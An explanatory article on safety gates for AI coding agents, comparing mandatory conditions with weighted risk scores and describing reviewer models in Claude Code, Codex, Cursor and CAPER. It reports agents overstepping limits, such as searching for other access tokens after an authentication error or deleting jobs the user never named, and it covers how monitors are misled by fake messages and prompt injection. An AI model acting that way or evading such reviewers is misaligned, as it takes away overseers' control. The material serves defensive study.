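- The *transition policy* selects the next step, such as verify, retry, escalate, defer, act or stop.
- *Human authority and capacity* names the accountable reviewer, the credentials they need, their deadline and the workload they can handle.
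- The *evidence schema* lists what the system must record at every step, including the versions of the context, rules and components in use.
- The *hard gates* are mandatory conditions, each of which returns pass, fail or unknown.

Permission depends on the last part and the transition policy together:

permit = (the next step is "act") and (every applicable mandatory condition passes)

An unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does, so a crashed check can't let anything through. Some commercial products do the opposite by default. In Grafana Cloud, a monitoring service, a request proceeds if the software can't reach the guard that should check it, unless the customer changes the setting.

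Zabolotnii proposes a minimum of six conditions. The action must be within bounds or approved, its context must be fresh and traceable, the evidence must be complete, the component must be eligible, a qualified reviewer must be available in time if the action needs one, and all earlier failures must be resolved.

His main example is an agent preparing a medication order. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the context condition fails and the transition policy selects "retry". After the agent refreshes the list, the order still needs a credentialed clinician who can respond within the limits on queue length and response time, so the next step is "escalate" rather than "act". A system that checked only whether each tool call was permitted could have let every call through.

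Five rules, which Zabolotnii calls invariants, must hold throughout:

1. A learned component, such as a language model, can't authorise a consequential action or change its own limits.
2. A failed or unknown mandatory condition blocks the action.
3. Low confidence may reduce the agent's autonomy, but high confidence doesn't waive a check.
4. If the required review can't take place in time with the right person, the agent defers or stops. A missed deadline never counts as approval.
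5. A missing record is an operational failure, and nobody may treat it as paperwork to fill in later.

The first invariant is stricter than Claude Code's auto mode, where the reviewer model's approval is enough for an action to proceed. Under the contract, the reviewer's decision would be one piece of evidence, and a consequential action would need permission from something other than a model.

### How a certain violation can pass

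Zabolotnii compares the contract with a scoring rule that blocks an action when the weighted sum of its risk signals reaches a threshold. He takes the threshold of 0.6 from a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines suspicious messages. Suppose the shop applied this threshold and the weights he uses to three yes-or-no signals: the supplier isn't on the approved list (0.45), the bank account is new (0.30) and the invoice number is a duplicate (0.25).

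| Signals present | Total | Decision at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved supplier | 0.45 | Pay |
| New account and duplicate invoice | 0.55 | Pay |
| Unapproved supplier and duplicate invoice | 0.70 | Refuse |
| Unapproved supplier and new account | 0.75 | Refuse |

The shop would pay an unapproved supplier even if it were certain of the violation, because the two clean signals keep the total below 0.6. With mandatory conditions, it would refuse in all four cases. Another guide from the same vendor avoids the problem by giving each hazard its own threshold.

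### When the two rules agree

The fault comes from the threshold, not from adding the signals. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals, the score and the mandatory conditions agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 in the example. The proof assumes that the weights and the threshold are positive, that both rules use the same detectors, and that each signal appears alone in at least one case.

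With a threshold of 0.25 or less, the two rules agree on every case. If no signal is present, the total is zero and both rules allow the action. If any signal is present, it contributes at least 0.25 and other signals can only add to that, so the total reaches the threshold and both rules block the action.

If the threshold is raised to 0.30, an invoice whose only fault is a duplicate number scores 0.25, so it passes the score check but fails the mandatory conditions. The same happens with any threshold above the smallest weight, which completes the proof. Only this second half needs the assumption that each signal can appear alone. If duplicate numbers turned up only on invoices from unapproved suppliers, a threshold of 0.30 would cause no disagreement.

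In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) finds a corresponding limit for checks that give grades. Each check returns a number from 0 to 1, where 0 is a veto, and the action runs if the weighted total reaches a threshold. A vetoed action can run only if the other checks can reach the threshold on their own. With three checks, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2.5, a veto always blocks the action because the other two checks add up to at most 2. But this threshold also blocks an action that scores 0.8 on all three checks, for a total of 2.4, even though no check vetoed it.

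Lavi (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*: when signals are combined into a weighted score, no choice of weights can guarantee that a required condition is met unless the score becomes an explicit set of hard constraints. In his example, repeated automated flags, a suspicious history and high model confidence give an account a total high enough for a platform's software to suspend it, even though nobody has checked whether the user's device was compromised or whether other users coordinated their reports.

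His proof assumes that the other signals can always add up to the threshold, which is false in Besanson's example. Besanson's first draft made a similar universal claim, and an independent reviewer refuted it with that example. Lavi could reply that a score with such a strict threshold amounts to a set of hard constraints, and Zabolotnii interprets his own result similarly. Writing the conditions out is still safer in practice, because if the shop later added a fourth signal with a weight of 0.10 and kept the threshold at 0.25, the new signal alone could never block a payment.

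### Tests on coding agents

Zabolotnii tested the rules on 174 constructed file changes of the kind a coding agent might propose. Half were harmless. The other 87 contained a deliberate fault, such as writing outside the permitted folders, hiding a password in the code or disabling a test. The gate was supposed to block 63 of these and send the other 24 to a person. Three yes-or-no detectors supplied the signals for the mandatory conditions and the scores. A permissions-only baseline checked only the stated file path and the format of the change.

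| Rule | Should block, but allowed | Should send to a person, but allowed | Harmless, but refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory conditions | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |
| Example score, threshold 0.6 | 56 of 63 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 87 |
| Best-tuned score, threshold 0.05 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 24 | 2 of 87 |
| Permissions only | 38 of 63 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 87 |

The best-tuned score made the same decision as the mandatory conditions in every case, including both mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii found it in hindsight by trying every order of the three weights with 19 thresholds, and 30 of these 114 combinations matched the mandatory conditions in every case. The comparison therefore supports the proof and gives no reason to think that mandatory conditions work better than a well-tuned score on yes-or-no signals.

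The zeros for the mandatory conditions also overstate how well the conditions work. In the first run, the conditions allowed 7 of the 24 changes that needed a person. The zeros came from a second run on the same cases, after Zabolotnii had improved the detectors.

### No rule replaces a missing detector

For a fairer test, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, write 124 new cases from the policy and a public description of the conditions, without seeing the gate or the earlier cases. By Codex's labels, the mandatory conditions and the best-tuned score allowed the same 35 of 79 faulty changes. Some of these were faults the detectors were not meant to catch, such as made-up placeholder passwords that the scanner ignores on purpose, and two passed only because of a flaw in the test setup. After corrections for these, the conditions and the score each allowed 16 of the 62 faults that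 the detectors should have caught, or 26%.

Eight of the 16 switched off tests in ways the detector didn't recognise, and seven hid real-looking credentials in places such as database addresses. If no detector responds to a fault, the total is zero and every mandatory condition passes, so changing how the signals are combined can't help. An attacker may also be able to suppress an existing detector. Zabolotnii cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a fake user message lowered a monitor's average suspicion score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of 10. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below the threshold for stopping the action.

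Adding detectors helps most when they fail on different cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% missed 5.2% together, almost five times the 1.1% expected from independent errors.

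A detector's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a combination. When Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, the rules missed about 20% fewer harmful actions, but three AI judges working together had already caught all the actions that the pack newly caught. None of the actions came from an attacker adapting to the detectors, so these figures don't show how well the combinations would work against one.

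### What the contract's tests leave out

The full contract also tracks what has changed between steps, which a simple list of conditions does not. On 18 hand-written sequences of events, it selected the intended step every time, while a version that used only the current conditions did so on 12. Some of the difference came from approvals that were no longer valid because the proposed action had changed since they were given.

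This advantage disappeared when Zabolotnii wrote a stronger program for comparison, with the same memory, review deadlines and retry limits but without the contract's code. Both programs controlled simulated requests to merge code and matched all 72 labels assigned by two AI judges. The result shows that ordinary software can implement the policy in more than one way, but it gives no reason to prefer the contract to another complete system.

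All of the cases are synthetic, and the measurements cover only coding work. The medication order is an illustration. Zabolotnii also chose the conditions that define a correct decision in the main test. The gate used in that test is private, so other researchers can't rerun it. Nobody has yet measured how much delay the contract's refusals would cause, or how the contract would perform with real reviewers.

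### Where offsetting makes sense

Zabolotnii's proof assumes clear yes-or-no signals, but real detectors are often noisy. If several detectors check for the same problem, such as invoice fraud, a clean result from one is a good reason to worry less about an alarm from another.

Engineers worked this out for networks of sensors that each report whether they have detected something. According to *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013), if the sensors' errors are independent, the best way to combine their reports is a weighted sum. Each sensor's weight is

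log [(catch rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)) / (miss rate × false-alarm rate)]

so more reliable sensors count for more. The sum appears because each report multiplies the odds of the event, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the shop's invoices is fraudulent. Detector A catches 90% of fraud and falsely flags 5% of genuine invoices, while detector B catches 60% and falsely flags 20%. Their weights are about 5.1 and 1.8. The last column uses the earlier thresholds for a reviewer who catches 90% of fraud.

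| Alarms | Chance of fraud | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.005% | Act |
| B only | 0.03% | Ask |
| A only | 0.9% | Ask |
| Both | 5.1% | Hold back |

If the shop required every invoice to pass every detector, it would block 24% of genuine invoices. With the weighted sum, it would hold back 1% of them and ask about 23%.

This only works if the shop knows the error rates and the errors are independent. Two AI judges like Yang's often miss the same cases, so adding their results would count much of the same evidence twice. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) also lists missing reports and changing conditions among the unsolved problems, and both also affect an agent's gate.

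The unapproved supplier is a different kind of signal because being on the approved list is a separate requirement, which a clean bank account can't satisfy. Besanson similarly argues that weighted sums are useful for choosing among actions that already meet every requirement, but shouldn't decide whether a requirement applies.

Scores can also rank cases when reviewers have time for only a few. In *STARS*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a score for what a tool can do in general with a score for the particular request. They tested the combined score on 450 tool calls involving indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Among the 10% of calls with the highest combined scores, 56% were high-risk, compared with 42% for the best scanner that checked only the tool and 36% for a random selection. On familiar kinds of attack,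 the combined score did no better than a simple score based on the tool's permissions.

A system that ranks calls well by risk still needs well-chosen thresholds. Zhang and colleagues compared two settings that ranked calls almost equally well, but on their validation data, one blocked no harmless calls and the other blocked 20% of them. The risk labels came partly from the researchers' own formula, so the exact percentages may not hold for real tools.

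### Using scores and conditions together

Several designs use mandatory conditions to rule actions out and scores to decide how closely to examine the rest. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) applies a weighted score to skills, add-on packages that give agents new abilities. The system tests skills with suspicious scores in an isolated environment and labels them malicious only if the test records harmful behaviour. An AWS scheme for grading agents has a minimum safety requirement separate from its overall score.

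In *RATION* (2026), a proposed access-control system, the monitor blocks any call that breaks an explicit rule. If a call would exceed a limit on the agent's accumulated activity, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half, to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level. After five such prompts the limit is 7.6 times its original value, so an agent that persists is allowed more and more activity.

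A designer can also turn graded signals into separate conditions. The small auditing model in *Token-Flow Firewall* (2026) can allow an action only if its risk is at most 0.20, its uncertainty at most 0.25 and its remaining risk at most 0.20, so a low risk score can't make up for high uncertainty. The same model produces all three scores, so one misjudgement could affect them all.

Some requirements can't be turned into conditions for software to check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. Before each purchase, software can check that the vendor is on an approved list and that a person has approved anything over €5,000. It can't reliably check whether the agent ranked the suppliers fairly, because that takes judgement and there is no precise rule to test. Koch would leave fairness to the system's design,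 regular audits and human review.

Conditions can also interfere if one of them changes the action. In a simulation by Besanson, one check replaces outdated prices in an agent's orders, and another blocks orders above a spending cap. One order was worth 31.06 at the old price, below its cap of 35.54, but 40.02 at the corrected price. If both checks run only on the original order, it goes through at the corrected price and exceeds the cap. In a scenario designed to expose this fault, 239 of 10,164 orders exceeded their caps this way. Running every check again on the corrected order stopped them all.

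## Checking each action before it runs

A coding agent may propose hundreds of actions in one session, nearly all of them harmless. Reviewing each one carefully would be slow and expensive, so Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor handle most actions with fixed rules and a *sandbox*, and leave the rest to a reviewer model. The rules allow or deny any action that matches a pattern. The sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network, lets the agent act freely where it can do little damage.

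### Rules and sandboxes

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines the layers for its own staff. Administrators make Codex run in a sandbox that limits where it can write files. A network policy lets it contact expected addresses, blocks others, such as a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Command rules let the agent read server logs or look at proposed code changes without asking. When Codex needs to do something else outside the sandbox, the request goes to the reviewer model. The software also logs prompts, approval decisions and results so security staff can later work out why the agent did something.

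Rules are fast and predictable, but a broad one can permit far more than its author intended. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Such a rule covers any Python program, including harmful ones.

Sandboxes have a different drawback, which is that they also stop useful work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then in a strict environment with a mostly read-only file system, a short list of permitted network addresses and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven of the tasks were impossible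 under the strict policy. On the others, the additional failures were mainly agents running out of time or finishing with a wrong solution, and few agents stopped early.

Those agents had no way to ask for an exception. A reviewer model can grant one, letting a single action run outside the sandbox while the restrictions still apply to everything else.

### What triggers a block

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might attempt something harmful. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. A gate can rarely identify the reason behind an action, so its triggers mostly concern what the action would do. Claude Code and Codex share five of these triggers. The examples come from Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation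 for Claude Code.

| Trigger | Actions that Claude Code blocks by default |
|---|---|
| Irreversible deletion | Destroying files that existed before the session; deleting cloud storage in bulk |
| Data leaving the trusted boundary | Sending sensitive data to an outside service; putting confidential material in a public repository |
| Use of credentials | Reading credentials that belong to the host machine and not to the task; printing a live access token |
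| Weakened security settings | Disabling automated code checks; removing a test that guards access control |
| Going beyond the request | Changing jobs on a shared cluster that the user didn't name; merging a code change that no person has approved |

OpenAI's documentation for Codex lists the first four in similar terms, and its reviewer also considers whether the user authorised the action.

Requests are often vague, which makes the fifth trigger the hardest to apply. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. In another incident, the agent hit an authentication error and started searching for other access tokens when it should have asked for permission.

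Some triggers also depend on facts that the command doesn't contain. Sending code to a repository may be routine if the repository is private, but a leak if it is public. To give its reviewer these facts, Anthropic's software now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code to it, and checks for unsaved work before running a command that would discard it.

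Users can lift many of the blocks, but a general permission isn't enough. To allow a *force push*, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name both the action and the branch. The approval normally covers only that one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

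These absolute prohibitions resemble the mandatory conditions in Zabolotnii's contract, except that a model still judges whether an action falls into the forbidden category. Instructions such as "don't push" also depend on a model's judgment. The reviewer treats them as a reason to block, but it finds them by rereading the conversation, and the message may disappear when the software shortens a long session. For a guarantee, Anthropic tells users to write a deny rule, which ordinary software enforces in every mode.

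### The three tiers of auto mode

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, the reviewer always ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even if the agent itself used a different model, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The default reviewer is now the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and auto mode is the normal starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The basic design has stayed the same. An action passes through three tiers in order:

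1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, including those that permit any Python program, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the reviewer.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, apart from edits to a list of protected files. The user can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
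3. Everything else goes to the reviewer model. This includes most commands to the operating system, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, perhaps because the check timed out, the software blocks the action, as Zabolotnii's contract would.

The third tier also covers *subagents*, agents to which the main agent hands part of its work. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent where a user's message would normally be, so anything in those instructions looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the assignment before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the assignment with what the user asked for. It then checks each action the subagent takes and, at the end, the subagent's whole record. If the final check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, but with a security warning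 at the top.

### What the reviewer model reads

The reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's own prose or the tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. An agent that wants to delete a file might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and the reviewer might believe it. Tool results can contain text from an attacker, so a separate program scans them for planted instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any.

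In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was less accurate on a set of overeager actions when it was shown the agent's messages and the tool results, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. A version given only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If tool results are removed and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does read tool results, along with the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, which OpenAI's documentation describes as rare.

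### Two stages, two error rates

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged, but it never sees the actions that the first stage passed. Adding it can therefore only lower the false-block rate and raise the miss rate. Anthropic measured both effects:

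| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

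In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to clean up a code change without mentioning overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

As with the refunds, most blocks will be mistaken if harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Among 10,000 actions, the two-stage reviewer would block about 40 of the 9,999 harmless ones and would catch the harmful one 83% of the time. That makes about 48 mistaken blocks for each harmful action caught, so about 98% of all blocks would be mistakes. The first stage alone would make roughly 910 mistaken blocks per catch. These ratios depend heavily on the assumed rate. If one action in 1,000 were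 harmful, the two-stage reviewer would make only about five mistaken blocks per catch.

A person who had to answer 48 needless prompts for each useful one might soon stop reading them. The ratio is acceptable in auto mode because a blocked agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a mistaken block typically leads to one retry. Harmful actions that the check misses matter more. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the check would miss one about every 59,000 actions.

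The same arithmetic applies to reports from companies that use auto mode. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But if the false-block rate is 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would contain a mistaken block even if no agent attempted anything harmful, so the figure can't show whether the denials were right.

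These companies combine the reviewer with other safeguards. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A Gusto engineer leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends manual review for such work, although in its test auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands and human testers blocked 13.6%.

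### Tests by outside organisations

Two outside organisations tested auto mode in 2026, both in arrangements with Anthropic, which published the results that August.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

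The result on the unseen attacks is more informative, because Anthropic could have fitted its changes to the other attacks. Neither figure replaces the 17%, because Apollo built its attacks to be malicious, while the 52 overeager actions came from agents that were trying to help.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection attacks, which rely on planted instructions. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with and without the reviewer models:

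| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode's perfect score is little evidence of how well its reviewer works, since the Claude models resisted almost every attack without one. A reviewer's effect is clearer in Codex, where it cut successful attacks by about 69%. Both agents used the same simple connection to a web browser, which lacked the protections built into the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the Codex figure may be out of date.

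### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released its reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate model approves or denies it in place of the user. Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox or give Codex new permissions.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
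- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone. The sandbox prevented most of the interruptions in this example, and a different sandbox would change the numbers. OpenAI's documentation therefore advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary, for instance by letting the agent write to one more folder, before making the reviewer more lenient.

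To estimate how often the reviewer blocked requests by mistake, the researchers gave it requests that users had approved. It approved 99.1% of them. If the users were always right, it wrongly blocked the other 0.9%. But users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so some of those blocks may have been correct.

Real sessions contain few dangerous actions, so the researchers measured the catch rate mostly on synthetic ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers write that most of the additional misses were not serious and that they often agreed with the reviewer's judgement.

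OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security, because its own testing found cases where the reviewer could be misled. It also says Auto-review does not protect against a *scheming* model, one that strategically hides its intentions. The reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, and a request can look harmless even when its purpose is harmful. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for scheming, including monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

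Anthropic also considers reviewing actions and monitoring reasoning complementary. Action review can catch a proposed action that breaks a rule even when the model's reasoning conceals its purpose, and monitoring can catch a harmful purpose revealed in the reasoning even when the model's actions look ordinary.

### Cursor's reviewer and the limits of comparison

Cursor, which also calls its reviewer Auto-review, uses a small model that can open and search the project's files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. They also found that models with less reasoning weren't always faster, since a model that struggled to understand an action could take longer and still give a worse answer.

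To test the reviewer, the company reduced about 12 hours of its developers' sessions to 6,122 labelled examples. It added synthetic cases in which the agent might read secrets, touch live data or follow untrusted instructions. The developers also ran the same case several times. If the reviewer's decisions were inconsistent, such as six allowed and four blocked, they usually found the policy was unclear and rewrote it.

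Cursor reports that its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it sees, but doesn't give a miss rate or a false-block rate. The block rate in OpenAI's snapshot works out to about 1%. Cursor's rate may be higher because its reviewer is stricter, its users' agents propose riskier actions, or its earlier layers handle more of the harmless actions before the reviewer sees them.

The developers' accuracy figures are hard to compare as well:

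| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of real tool calls | 17% of real overeager actions; 5.7% of synthetic data leaks |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions |
| Cursor Auto-review | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI's miss rate is lower than the 17% for Anthropic's auto mode, but it was measured on synthetic cases. Auto mode did much better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although its synthetic set covered only data leaks. Ranking the reviewers would require testing them on the same actions with the same labels.

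### When a request leaves out the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode missed a larger share of harmful actions than Anthropic had reported. The researchers also tested Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, and looked for the cause.

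Across the three products, the agents proposed 143 actions that were outside the scope permitted by the test's answer key. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, but the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files. The request didn't mention ownership, so the reviewer couldn't have known about the restriction.

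The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its scope. One such sentence allowed the agent to delete files only if they were in the development environment, belonged to a user named alex and were part of a particular component. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again:

| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Harmless blocked, original request | Harmless blocked, scope stated |
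|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas auto mode's second stage lowered one and raised the other. The sentence also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

The benefit would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, so each one contained exactly the rules the reviewer needed. They didn't test incomplete or mistaken sentences, and a user who forgets to mention ownership in the request may forget it in the scope statement too.

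Using a stronger model as the reviewer was a less reliable fix. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and understanding what users wanted. But when Yang and colleagues gave Codex and Qwen Code stronger reviewers without stating the scope, misses didn't fall. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and the software counts a refusal as a block. Mistaken blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

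The study also tested whether reading tool results helps a reviewer. With nine models under a common procedure, adding tool results didn't help when the request left out the scope. When the request stated the scope, adding them reduced the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. This suggests that Anthropic loses some accuracy by removing tool results. The study didn't include hostile text in what the reviewers read, so it didn't measure how much protection Anthropic gains by removing them.

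Some errors came from how the reviewer combined its signals. Codex's reviewer rates both the risk of an action and how clearly the user authorised it. In one run with the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. A lower risk rating made up for missing permission, just as clean signals offset the supplier's lack of approval in the weighted score. Making authorisation a mandatory condition would have blocked all 76.

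### CAPER: running the command first

Even when it is clear exactly what the user permits, a reviewer may be unable to predict what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the standard command, "make clean" followed by "make". What "make clean" deletes depends on a file in the project called the Makefile. In one project it removes only temporary files, but in another it also removes the source code and the project's history. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

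Their system, CAPER, runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

1. The software takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, records what happens and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of lasting file changes, attempted network connections, visible output, and any reading of passwords or other protected data.
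4. A reviewer model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, the software keeps the changes and gives the output to the agent. If the reviewer blocks it, the software restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The third step reduces the evidence to a manageable size. The raw record of a command is typically tens of kilobytes, most of it irrelevant, while half of the reports were under one kilobyte. In one test, a user asked for a database migration, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The reviewer blocked the command because data had apparently been lost. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the data intact.

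Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. The first, SABER, has 682 ordinary development requests that can lead to harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also damages another file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the safe version is always a mistake.

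| Gate | Harmful outcomes, SABER | Harmful outcomes, damaging tools | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode, with non-Anthropic models | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The six existing systems in the comparison had harmful outcomes in at least 14.8% of the SABER tasks and at least 35.3% of the tasks with damaging tools. The auto mode row doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells, because the researchers used a small GLM model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. The two middle rows make the fairest comparison because the systems in them use the same software, agent and reviewer model but differ in how they decide whether to approve an action.

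The researchers also corrected SABER's scoring program after finding that it counted some harmless commands as harmful. CAPER had the lowest rate under the original scoring too, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next-best existing system. The developers produced these results themselves and ran each task only once.

Observing a command's effects helped mostly by reducing mistaken blocks. With CAPER's report of the observed effects, the reviewer model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Without the report, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When a model instead predicted the effects from the project's files, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with CAPER, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins because the predictions left it uncertain.

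Who judges the effects, and when, also matters. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, shows the agent a summary of the changes after each command and lets the agent undo them. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm. CAPER instead has a separate model decide whether to keep the changes before they become permanent.

This protection made the agent somewhat less productive. On SABER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% with no gate, partly because it declined or paused more often. The snapshot and related steps added only about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, on top of the roughly three seconds the reviewer model usually took.

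CAPER can undo only what happens inside the container, so the network has to stay off while the command runs. Otherwise, the command could send a message or change a remote database, which CAPER couldn't reverse. With the network off, the report shows which address the command tried to reach, but not what would have happened if it had connected. Wu and colleagues suggest that a real deployment could send such requests to a stand-in server that records them and returns placeholder answers.

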